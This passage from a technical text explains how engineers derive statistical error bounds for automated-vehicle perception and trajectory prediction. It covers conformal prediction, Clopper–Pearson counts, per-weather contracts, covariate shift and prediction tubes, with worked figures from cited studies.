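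The 299 clean frames of the braking contract are the special case n = k = 299, where the bound is the largest of the 299 errors and the probability above becomes 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does the same calculation in reverse, using the inverse of the Beta distribution to find the size of the calibration set.

A shortcut in common use avoids the Beta distribution. Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, run the ordinary procedure with a smaller miss rate

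α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where 1 − δ is the confidence. It is correct but far too cautious for small miss rates. With α = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and n = 999, the square root is 0.039, so α′ is negative and there is no finite bound. The shortcut needs more than 15,000 frames for a claim that the exact calculation supports with 299.

Both versions require frames drawn independently from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone does not guarantee that the calibration errors settle around their long-run distribution.

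If an assessor checks the bound on fresh data, the measured coverage may fall slightly short of the target by chance. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of measured coverage, accounting for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. When the bound is the 990th smallest of 999 calibration errors and the test set has 1,000 frames, the standard deviation is about 0.44 percentage points. A measured coverage of 98.5% is therefore not evidence of a mistake, but 97% would be.

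### Guarantees that either hold or fail

Some guarantees cover outputs that are simply right or wrong, such as the colour of a traffic light, so they have no error size. Engineers can also classify a measurable error as acceptable or not by fixing a limit in advance. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) do this in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* for a network that estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway, where an error may count as a failure if it exceeds a specified bound. They describe the errors with a Gaussian process, a model in which the errors at different points jointly follow a normal distribution. The accuracy of their probabilities therefore depends on how well that model describes the errors, whereas counting failures requires no such model.

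The standard tool for such counts is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which carries the names of two statisticians who published it in 1934. Suppose f of n independent tests fail. The bound takes the failure rate p at which so few failures would be just barely plausible:

P(at most f failures in n tests, each with failure probability p) = δ

The success rate is then at least 1 − p with confidence 1 − δ. If none of the n tests fail, the left-hand side is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the guaranteed success rate is δ^(1/n). For 1,000 tests without a failure and a confidence of 99.9%, this gives 0.001^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9931, or 99.31%. The tests can't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.69% at that confidence. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed success rate is 99.70%. A single failure would lower the 99.9% confidence figure to 99.08%.

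This is the same formula as for the conformal bound, with f = n − k. Nine failures in 999 tests give a success rate of at least 98.4% at 95% confidence, and one calibration set in twenty falls short of that same figure. The engineer may therefore read a limit off the calibration errors and count the misses on the same data, provided that she fixed the position k beforehand and adjusts nothing else to those data. The perception contracts that were fitted and refitted to the samples later used as evidence broke this rule.

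Repeating the test also invalidates its confidence level. If a team gives a network with a 99% success rate up to 20 tries at the 299-frame test, with a new batch after every failure, the network has a 64% chance of passing without any improvement.

### How much data a small miss rate needs

The position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ has to exist in a list of n errors, so (n + 1)(1 − α) can be at most n. Rearranged, this gives the smallest miss rate that n examples allow:

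α ≥ 1/(n + 1)

With 999 frames, the lowest miss rate for which the engineer can get a finite bound is one in 1,000, and that bound is the largest error she has seen. If she asks for a lower rate, the formula returns an infinite bound. This is correct, because 999 frames are too few to bound errors much rarer than one in 1,000.

A stated confidence raises the requirement by a factor that hardly depends on α, about three for 95% and about seven for 99.9%:

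| Miss rate α | Frames for a finite bound, on average over calibration sets | Frames at 95% confidence | Frames at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

These figures are minimums. With only that much data, the bound equals the largest error in the set, so it depends on a single frame, and one wrong label can double it. With more data, the engineer can use an error ranked below the largest, which is more stable.

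Even at one miss in a million frames, a camera that delivers ten frames per second still misses about once every 28 hours. Most single misses are harmless, but no realistic amount of labelled data would let the contract rule them out.

A bound that has to hold at every true state, and not just on average, needs even more data. In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) derive such a bound for a network that estimates the state of a simulated one-tenth-scale car from lidar. They lay a grid over the possible states and collect a separate calibration set at each grid point. For a fixed state, the result describes where the estimates fall, like the set M(x) of a perception contract. To bound the unknown state from an estimate, they take the largest bound on the whole grid and add a margin for the states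 between the points. This margin is proportional to the grid spacing and to how sharply the sensor and the network can react to a change of state. With α = 1%, every grid point needs at least 99 readings, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a test track.

### What the network's own figures are good for

Many networks already output something that looks like an error bound. A detector gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The networks in an ensemble, which are trained separately for the same task, disagree more on some images than on others. A network with the extra output that Kendall and Gal proposed predicts a variance. None of these figures has been compared with errors on held-out data, and a detection score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such boxes are right. Networks trained on the same images can also agree on a wrong answer.

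A network's predicted standard deviations can still be useful inside a conformal bound. The engineer divides each error by the standard deviation σ predicted for that frame, and sorts these ratios instead of the errors. If the chosen ratio is 3, the bound is 3σ, which is narrow for an easy frame and wide for a hard one. If the network predicts half the correct σ on every frame, all the ratios double, the chosen ratio becomes 6, and the bound in metres stays the same. Calibration therefore corrects a wrong scale, but not a wrong ranking of frames. If σ is small for overturned lorries, where the errors are large, the misses will be concentrated on overturned lorries even though the overall miss rate stays at 1%.

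Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, measured the gain on three driving image datasets. Their detector predicts a variance for each edge of a box. They trained one version on KITTI and another on BDD, and also ran the BDD version on CODA, which it had not seen in training. They randomly split each dataset's detections 100 times, using 80% for calibration and 20% for testing. A true box counts as covered if the enlarged box contains all of it. The overlap is the area the enlarged and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together, so a higher value means a tighter bound.

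| Dataset | Detections | Coverage, fixed margin | Coverage, margin scaled by σ | Overlap, fixed margin | Overlap, margin scaled by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 37,189 | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Ries and colleagues conclude that scaling gives tighter boxes without sacrificing coverage. Coverage does fall by two or three percentage points, but it stays above the guaranteed level in every case. That level is only 60% because they allowed each of the four edges a miss rate of 10%, and in the worst case these add up to 40%. The measured coverage is higher because several edges often miss in the same box.

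Ries and colleagues note that the predicted variances were typically miscalibrated, so they tried correcting them before use. This changed the overlap by less than one percentage point. The result fits the argument about scale, since such a correction mostly rescales σ, which the conformal step does anyway.

These results provide little evidence about the coverage levels a safety contract would need. Covering 99% of whole boxes allows each edge to miss in only 0.25% of cases, which requires at least 399 calibration boxes and much wider margins. The trend is already visible at a promised level of 80%, where the overlap in a variant of the method on KITTI fell to 70% with scaled margins and to 59% with fixed ones.

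In the CODA experiment, the detector had been trained on other data, but the error bound was calibrated and tested on boxes from CODA. The experiment shows that calibrating on data like the test data can make up for training the network on different data. It doesn't test a bound calibrated in one place and used in another, where exchangeability fails.

In the variant on KITTI, cars, cyclists and pedestrians each have their own margins, which can be tighter than shared ones, but the automated vehicle has only the detector's prediction of the class. Ries and colleagues therefore first compute a set of classes that should contain the right one with a probability of 99%, and then use the largest margin of any class in the set. The sets contained 1.8 classes on average. With a 10% miss rate per edge, the overlap dropped from 75.0% to 68.5% for fixed margins and from 80.4% to 76.7% for scaled ones,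 so uncertainty about the class reduced the overlap by more than separate margins had increased it.

The calculation can use detection scores in a similar way. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) trains a function to compute the error score from 13 features of a box, including its detection score, its size and its distance from the edge of the picture. In object detection tests on data that included the driving sets BDD100K and Cityscapes, this function reduced the interval width from 102 to 51 pixels at the same 90% coverage and added about 3.5 ms of computation per frame. Ensembles can also supply the scale, but every member has to process every frame, so Ries and colleagues preferred a variance from a single run.

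### Objects without a box

All the detector figures so far describe only boxes that the detector reported. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no box and therefore no error to enter in the sorted list. Ries and colleagues count predictions as their samples, so their coverage apparently excludes missed objects.

Coverage of detected pedestrians can be much higher than coverage of all pedestrians. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross in front of the car, the detector finds 950 of them, and the bound covers 99% of the boxes the detector reports. About 940 pedestrians, or 94%, are then inside their bounds. An engineer who sets the braking threshold from the "99% coverage" in the contract would expect about 10 pedestrians to be outside their bounds, but the detector has missed 50 entirely.

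One remedy is to compute an error for each true object rather than for each reported box, and to assign an infinite error to any object the detector misses. These infinite errors come last in the sorted list. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians and the contract allows 1%, the chosen position falls among them and the bound is infinite, which means that no finite margin around the reported boxes could satisfy the contract.

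The other remedy is to write two guarantees. The first limits the share of relevant objects that the detector may miss, and the engineer supports it by counting misses and applying the Clopper–Pearson bound. The second limits the position error of the objects it finds. Two guarantees are easier to work with because the failures need different fixes. A wider margin helps when a box is misplaced, but an overlooked pedestrian calls for a second sensor or a better detector. Adding the two miss rates gives a safe upper limit for the total. Both remedies require someone to identify the true objects independently of the detector and to decide which ones are relevant (a pedestrian 150 m away behind a hedge probably isn't).

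### Calibrating on whole rooms

*Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) includes overlooked obstacles in the error score. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, walks through rooms full of chairs, and a pre-trained detector reports up to 15 boxes around the obstacles. The score is the distance by which all the boxes must grow until together they contain every visible part of every chair. An overlooked chair raises the score because a box around another chair has to grow enough to cover both. Chairs that the robot can't see from where it stands don't count, and the planner has to treat the hidden space as unknown.

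The method is distinctive in using the room as its unit of calibration. Mei and colleagues generated 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs. In every room they ran the detector from 400 fixed robot states and kept only the worst score. The sorted list therefore has 400 entries, one per room, although the detector processed 160,000 views.

There are two reasons to score each room by its worst view instead of scoring every view separately. First, views of one room resemble each other, like successive frames of one run, so 160,000 separate scores would suggest more precision than data from 400 rooms can support. Second, the planner chooses where the robot goes, and therefore which views the detector gets. A bound calibrated on randomly chosen positions may fail on the positions that a particular planner leads the robot to, such as those close to a chair. The robot's own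 movement causes this distribution shift. A bound on the worst view in a room still holds under the shift, even if someone replaces the planner, as long as the robot keeps to the sampled states.

Mei and colleagues allowed failure in 15% of rooms and required 99% confidence. By the binomial calculation above, about 43 of the 400 rooms may then exceed the bound, rather than 60 (15% of 400). Meeting this limit required growing every box by 0.75 m in each direction. When they calibrated on the error rate averaged over rooms and states, 0.05 m was enough. The first margin is 15 times as large because it has to hold in every view of most rooms, while the second has to hold only in most views.

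With the larger margin, the robot never hit a chair in 100 new simulated rooms, and the share of rooms with an overlooked obstacle stayed below the permitted level for every level tested. With the averaged bound, that share exceeded the permitted level each time. Training the detector further on 100 additional rooms reduced the margin to 0.65 m with the same guarantee.

A margin of 0.75 m around every chair leaves little room to walk, but the robot can recover some of it by combining views. The guarantee covers all views of a room at once, so in a room where it holds, every enlarged set of boxes contains all the visible chairs. The robot can therefore treat a spot as free if at least one view has shown it to be free, and the occupied area shrinks as the robot walks. This would be dangerous with a guarantee for single frames, because one wrong frame among many would be enough to delete a chair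 from the map.

The margin also depends on how the network represents the robot's surroundings. When the chairs stood at an angle, boxes aligned with the walls fitted them badly, so the margin rose to 1.10 m and the robot often got stuck. With a network that marks each small patch of floor as free or occupied, the robot reached the goal far more often and was just as safe.

Tests with the real robot gave more mixed results. At walking pace in 30 rooms, it avoided the chairs in 90% of the runs, while with the averaged bound it collided in half of them. At 1.5 m/s it collided in three of 15 rooms, or 20%, against a target of 15%. This is consistent with the target, because a true rate of 15% would produce three or more collisions in 15 runs about 40% of the time. The theorem didn't strictly apply to these tests, because the calibration rooms were simulated and contained up to five chairs, whereas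 the real ones contained between four and eight. Mei and colleagues used depth measurements rather than colour images to keep the simulation close to reality, which makes the transfer plausible but doesn't restore exchangeability.

Their obstacles also stood still, unlike those on a road. The choice of unit still applies to driving, but it leaves far fewer entries for calibration. Suppose a manufacturer records 400 independent drives of 20 minutes each at ten frames per second. If each frame is an entry, the calibration set has 4.8 million entries and seems to allow a miss rate of about one in five million. If each drive is an entry, the set has only 400, and the lowest rate it allows for drives in which the bound fails at any point is one in 401. Requiring 99% confidence raises that rate to about one in 87.

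## Guarantees that depend on driving conditions

A bound calibrated on a mixture of clear and foggy frames may hold in clear air and fail in fog. Suppose 2% of frames are foggy. The 2 m bound from the braking example could fail in half of them and still have 99% coverage, provided it never failed in clear air. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. They distinguish marginal coverage, an average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which has to hold for the particular patient or, in a car, the particular frame.

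In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured the effect for missed objects. The car ignores boxes whose detection score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Taylor and colleagues chose the threshold by conformal risk control, a method related to conformal prediction that limits an average loss. Here the loss was the share of objects missed in an image, and the limit was 20%. The images came from DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand.

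With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog, and its miss rate there exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits into calibration and test images. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% of the objects in every kind and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Meeting the miss limit at night led to many more false alarms. On the BDD100K driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days let the detector miss 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car can't brake for that many phantom objects, so this detector is not good enough for night driving at that limit, whatever the threshold. Separate thresholds make each condition meet the limit by itself, but they didn't improve the overall trade-off between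 misses and false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues assigned a fixed penalty to each miss and each false alarm, the total penalty with per-weather thresholds was 0.98 to 1.03 times the total with a single threshold.

### One contract for each situation

CUBICS, a framework from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, applies the same idea to the whole contract. Engineers choose a few context dimensions, such as rain (yes or no), wind (low or high) and time (day or night). Each combination of values is a situation, so these three dimensions split the operational design domain into eight situations. The contract's assumption is a belief about which situation the car is in, and each situation has its own guarantee. Herd and colleagues assume that within one situation the component fails with a roughly constant probability, so its successes and failures can be counted like coin tosses.

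They turn the counts into guarantees with subjective logic, a calculus that divides a judgement about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. After r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

where W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no claim. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the success probability that one would assume without any data, usually 0.5. The expected success probability is

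E = b + a·u

This is ordinary Bayesian statistics in another notation, since E is the mean of a Beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. The uncertainty u depends only on the number of observations and is higher when there are fewer of them, so u = 0.08 does not mean the estimate has an 8% chance of being wrong.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a YOLOv12 detector and the validation images of BDD100K, which are labeled with weather and time of day. Each person in an image counts as one trial, which succeeds if the detector finds that person. The guarantee therefore concerns recall, the share of people present that the detector finds.

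| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.6531 | 0.3468 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.6499 | 0.3497 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.5782 | 0.4164 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.2083 | 0.7083 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

In the last row, the detector found 5 people and missed 17, so the denominator is 5 + 17 + 2 = 24. Belief is 5/24, disbelief is 17/24 and uncertainty is 2/24. Expected recall is belief plus half the uncertainty, or 5/24 + 1/24 = 0.25. The pooled figure of 0.653 comes from 24,650 people, so these 22 barely affect it.

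Twenty-two people is a small sample, but it is enough to show a problem at foggy dawn. If the people were independent trials, the Clopper–Pearson calculation would put recall there below 42% with 95% confidence. People in the same photograph probably aren't independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. The same counts support a guaranteed recall of only about 9%, so a contract that promised the expected recall of 25% would promise more than the data can support.

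Herd and colleagues distinguish two cases that call for action. The detector needs improvement if recall is too low and the uncertainty is small, and the situation needs more tests if recall looks adequate but the uncertainty is large. They put foggy dawn in the second group, but its expected recall is 0.25, so it belongs in a third group with low recall and little data. Their advice to keep the car out of such conditions or collect more data there is still sensible.

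The expected value E is also a poor way to rank situations with little test data, so it needs to be read together with the uncertainty u. The validation set contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. This gives an uncertainty of 2/3 and an expected recall of 1/3, which comes entirely from the base rate. A situation with no observations gets an expected recall of 0.5, twice that of foggy dawn.

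### Averaging over the situations

A safety case for the whole car may need one figure per component. CUBICS computes it by averaging the guarantees for all situations, each weighted by the belief that the situation occurs. For people, the averaged recall is 0.6532, the same as the pooled recall, because the weights come from the same images. But its uncertainty is 21.4 times that of the pooled recall. The uncertainty is 15.2 times as large for bicycles, 24.6 times for cars and 21.0 times for trucks.

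Herd and colleagues give two reasons for the increase. The average keeps the uncertainty of situations with little data, and it adds the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs. A rough calculation suggests that much of the factor comes from the number of situations. A situation with n of the N people has a weight of n/N and an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2), so it contributes about 2/N, whether it is common or rare. The whole pooled set also has an uncertainty of about 2/N, so splitting it by five kinds of weather and three times of day would give a factor of up to 15, before adding the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

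After this increase, the averaged uncertainty for people is still only 0.0017, which gives no indication that the detector misses most people at foggy dawn. The average is more useful for adapting the figure to another fleet. For example, if a tenth of the people its cars met were at foggy dawn, the expected recall would fall from 65% to about 61%. The decision to stop driving in fog must still be based on the separate guarantees.

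### When the weather is uncertain too

When the driving situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations by their estimated probabilities. For example, if the detector misses a person when the estimate is 80% for situation A and 20% for situation B, A's failure count rises by 0.8 and B's by 0.2.

The published experiments did not test this rule. In a simulation of 5,000 cycles with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true rates, but the program was always given the correct situation. In the BDD100K study, each image had a fixed label. A weakness of the rule is that if a weather classifier regularly assigns a 20% probability to fog on clear days, a fifth of each easy detection goes into the record for fog.

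Herd and colleagues came closest to this problem when they deliberately moved up to half of the clear-day observations into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns. Recall rose moderately for snowy nights, which had plenty of data. Moving even a few observations had a visible effect for foggy dawns. They conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and don't lead to overconfident claims, and they write that uncertainty increases as more observations are moved.

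Their own formula gives the opposite result. If 1% of the clear-day observations are mislabeled as foggy dawn, they add about 42 people to the 22 who belong there. This raises the expected recall at foggy dawn from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowers the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. With 10%, the figures are 0.63 and 0.004. The guarantee for the worst situation then looks almost as good as the one for a clear day and appears to rest on ample data. A contract of this kind needs an additional assumption that limits how often the weather label is wrong, and the limit has to be strictest for the rarest conditions. That limit may be hard to meet with a camera alone, since the weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not separate fog from other weather.

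Within a situation, CUBICS gives a missed person nearby the same weight as one far away, and it can hide poor detection of a particular group, such as people in dark clothing at night. It also never discounts old observations, so if a network gets worse, its record remains too favourable.

### Separate error bounds and their cost

The counts in CUBICS suit guarantees that either hold or fail. For a measured quantity such as distance error, engineers can instead sort the calibration frames by situation and compute a conformal bound for each. The estimator's contract might then allow an excess of 1.5 m in clear air and 4 m in fog, and the car would begin to brake at 36.5 m or 39 m, respectively. If the car can't tell whether the air is clear or foggy, it can use the larger bound, as Ries and colleagues did for objects of uncertain class.

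Each situation needs its own sufficiently long list. A coverage of 99% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 frames, so eight situations require at least 2,392. Each of the eight statements has its own 5% risk of error. If all eight are to hold together with 95% confidence, a safe method is to divide the 5% by eight, which raises the requirement to 505 frames per situation and 4,040 in total.

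These totals assume that engineers can choose which situations to collect frames from. If they rely on ordinary driving instead, they need far more frames, because they must keep collecting until they have enough of the rarest situation. If people at foggy dawn were as rare as they are in the BDD100K validation images, finding 299 of them would take about 335,000 labelled people. Finer divisions quickly increase the amount of data needed, since ten yes-or-no dimensions give 1,024 situations. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) computes the bounds for many groups together, but it also has difficulty with rare groups, because its limit on how far a group's coverage can deviate from the target is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data.

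True coverage also varies more from one calibration set to another when the group is small. With 99 frames, the bound is the largest of the 99 errors, and one calibration set in twenty gives a true coverage below 97%, which means more than three times the permitted miss rate. With eight such groups, the chance that at least one has coverage below 97% is about a third. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a guarantee for the single predictor in use instead of the average over all calibration sets.

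For inputs that practically never repeat, such as camera images, a 99% guarantee for every single frame is impossible without further assumptions, so it cannot simply replace guarantees for groups. No calibration set contains the exact image that the car will see next, and nothing in the data rules out a jump in the errors at that image. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that any method promising such coverage for every possible distribution must give bounds of infinite average length.

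A weaker guarantee is 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of all frames. A bound that fails in at most 0.02% of all frames meets this guarantee, because even if all the failures fell into one such group, they would make up at most 1% of it. A finite bound of this kind requires at least 4,999 calibration frames and will be very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the groups are not specified in advance. The practical alternative is to specify them, which *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as perhaps the simplest relaxation. A contract with such bounds gives no guarantee for any group that was not specified.

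### Letting the data draw the borders

In CUBICS, engineers set the boundaries between situations, whereas the uncertainty wrappers of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering derive them from data. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) describe a wrapper in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* as a program around the network that treats the network as a black box and estimates the probability that its current output is wrong.

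Engineers list quality factors, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and equip the car to measure them, for instance with a rain sensor. A decision tree then learns which combinations of factors separate inputs with many errors from inputs with few. Each leaf, or end point of the tree, represents one situation. Engineers use new data representative of the intended use to calculate an upper limit on the error probability in each leaf, at a chosen confidence level. A second model estimates whether the car is within the intended scope, for example by checking whether its GPS position is in Germany. In a safety contract, the second model estimates whether the assumption holds, and the tree provides the guarantee.

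Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested an uncertainty wrapper for German traffic sign recognition in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They added artificial rain, haze, dirt and six other defects to real photographs, in combinations drawn from German weather records and street locations. The network misread 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over successive images of the same sign cut this to 5.57%. The wrapper could then bound the error probability at 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence, for 65.9% of the cases.

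Every leaf had to contain at least 200 calibration samples. Even with no errors, a leaf of 200 samples cannot support a limit below 3.4% at 99.9% confidence, so the 0.72% must come from a much larger leaf. The 99.9% is also less reliable than it appears, because all the calibration images derive from 392 recorded approaches to a sign. Groß and colleagues altered each recording in 28 ways, so the samples in a leaf are hardly independent. They took every image from within the intended scope and left out the scope model, so the study tested only the guarantee.

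The tree may put a pedestrian at 14.9 m and one at 15.1 m in different leaves and give them very different error probabilities. These probabilities are still valid on average within each leaf, but a car that adapts its speed to them might brake and accelerate for no visible reason. Gerber and colleagues tested five methods with softer borders on simulated pedestrians, and all of them smoothed the jumps. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising but were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses no fixed borders and gives more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the current one. Its guarantee applies to a verdict on whether a planned path is safe.

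A wrapper estimates how likely a given output is to be wrong, while conformal prediction returns a set that should contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compares the two methods and also combines them. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities, and the combination gave the sets with the best conditional coverage.

### Conditions outside the calibration data

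All these guarantees apply only to conditions like those in the calibration data. Suppose the 2 m bound fails in 0.5% of clear frames and 25% of foggy ones. If 2% of frames are foggy, it fails in just under 1% of all frames, which the contract allows. If the manufacturer sells the car on a coast where 30% of frames are foggy, the rate rises to almost 8%, even though the network is the same and fails just as often in each condition as before.

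Separate bounds for fog and clear air still hold under this particular shift. If each bound has 99% coverage in its own condition, coverage is also 99% for any mixture of the two.

Engineers can instead keep a single bound and reweight the calibration data. Each error's weight is the frequency of its condition in use divided by that condition's frequency in the calibration data. On the coast, foggy frames count 30/2 = 15 times and clear ones 70/98 ≈ 0.71 times. The bound is the error below which 99% of the total weight lies. That total must include a weight for the new frame, which replaces the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. With 1,000 calibration frames, 20 of them foggy, the total weight is 1,000 before the new frame is added. A new foggy frame adds 15, which is 1.5% of the new total and more than the permitted 1%. The bound in fog is therefore infinite, because 20 foggy frames are too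 few for reweighting to give a finite one.

*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses the term covariate shift for this kind of change, in which the frequencies of inputs change but the distribution of errors for a given input does not. Reweighting therefore adds three assumptions to the contract: the ratio of new to old frequencies is known, every condition met in use also occurs in the calibration data, and the distribution of errors under a given condition has not changed. The third assumption failed for the quadcopter with the altered camera buffer. Its pictures looked the same, so no weighting of the old data would have revealed the larger errors. Czarnecki and Salay name misaligned sensors as another case in which operation no longer matches training.

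The engineer does not need to know the ratio exactly. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives bounds that hold for every covariate shift in a class the engineer specifies beforehand. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* extends this to shifts that also change the relation between inputs and true values, again within a stated class. The contract then assumes that the real shift belongs to the class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that the right class is usually unknown and that such guarantees are impossible for arbitrary shifts.

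A shift budget requires only a limit on the size of the shift, not a description of it. The usual measure of size is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Since a miss is an event, the miss rate can rise by at most ε if the distributions in calibration and use differ by at most ε. An engineer who wants 99% coverage and allows for ε = 0.5% calibrates the bound to 99.5%, which doubles the number of frames she needs.

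For small miss rates this budget is very tight. With ε = 1%, the bound would have to never fail on the calibration distribution. Reweighting or separate bounds can handle a move from 2% to 30% fog, but a budget can't, because the distance is at least 28%. The limit is also hard to verify, because nobody can measure the distance between two distributions of camera images that precisely. Taylor and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to calibration data that seem far from the current case. On synthetic series with abrupt changes, it lowered the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. But the penalty for the remaining shift is unknown in practice, so they regard the weights as heuristics.

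## Bounds on the predicted movement of other road users

A perception network estimates something that is already fixed when the camera takes its picture, such as the distance to an obstacle, whereas a predictor has to estimate something that has not happened yet, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Labelled data for prediction is easy to collect, because engineers only have to wait two seconds and record where the pedestrian went. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, suggest that roadside sensors could collect this data continuously to keep the error bounds up to date, though they did not test the idea.

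The errors themselves are harder to reduce. A pedestrian at the kerb may not have decided whether to cross, and more training data cannot reveal a decision she has not made. Waiting and crossing may both be likely, so a single best guess can be far off even if the network has learned all it can. She also watches the car, and may cross if it slows down or wait if it speeds up, so her path depends partly on how the car acts on the prediction.

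### From single steps to a whole path

Suppose the predictor gives her position every 0.1 s for the next 2 s, or 20 steps. The simplest contract specifies a region for each step. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) computes such regions for highway vehicles, with a separate conformal bound for each step so that the regions can grow as the prediction reaches further ahead.

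If each of the 20 regions has 95% coverage, the share of paths that stay inside all of them can be anywhere from zero to 95%. It is 95% if the misses all fall on the same paths, about 36% if misses at different steps are independent, and zero if the misses at each step fall on a different twentieth of the paths.

A car that has to stay clear of the pedestrian for the full two seconds needs a tube, a sequence of regions that contains the pedestrian's whole path with 95% probability. One method splits the permitted 5% miss rate evenly over the 20 steps, which leaves 0.25% per step and requires at least 399 recorded paths. The other scores each recorded path by its largest error at any step and sorts the scores. The 5% then applies to a single list, so 19 paths are enough.

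Requiring a stated confidence raises both minimum numbers of paths. For one score per path, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a minimum of 59 paths at 95% confidence. If all 20 separate bounds must hold together with 95% confidence, dividing the remaining 5% by 20 as well gives a minimum of 2,394.

The single score makes the tube too wide at the early steps, because errors grow with time. Suppose they are typically 0.1 m at the first step and 2 m at the last. The largest error on a path then nearly always comes from the last steps, so the tube's radius is at least 2 m from the start. A pedestrian standing 1.5 m from the car's path would count as possibly in it after a tenth of a second. Engineers therefore divide each error by a scale for its step, such as the typical error there, and take the largest ratio. If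 the calibrated ratio is 3, the tube's radius grows from 0.3 m to 6 m.

The scales have to come from data outside the calibration set. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) sets them beforehand and keeps them fixed during calibration and testing. Bad scales do not reduce coverage, but they can make the tube much too wide. If the scale for one step is three times too small, that step may dominate the score and make the tube up to three times too wide at all the other steps.

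In the same proposal, a missing prediction counts as an infinite error, and if the predictor fails on the road, the car has to assume that the object could be anywhere. The guarantee covers only the objects and times listed in advance. With time steps 0.5 s apart, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m from one step to the next, so the contract also needs a limit on how far other road users can move between steps.

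### Region sizes on recorded drives

Shu and colleagues use a third method, which models how errors at different steps occur together. They split the calibration data in half. One half gives the distribution of errors at each step, and the other shows how often large errors coincide, so the bounds don't have to assume the worst case, in which large errors never coincide. The data came from nuPlan, which contains more than 1,300 hours of real driving. The predictor, GameFormer, predicted several possible paths for each road user over the next 8 s. They set separate bounds along and across the road for each kind of scene.

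| Scene | Coverage (target 80%) | Area | Coverage (target 90%) | Area | Coverage (target 95%) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 m² | 96.9% | 96 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Roundabout | 84.8% | 41 m² | 92.8% | 118 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 69 m² | 88.3% | 233 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 303 m² | 91.6% | 691 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

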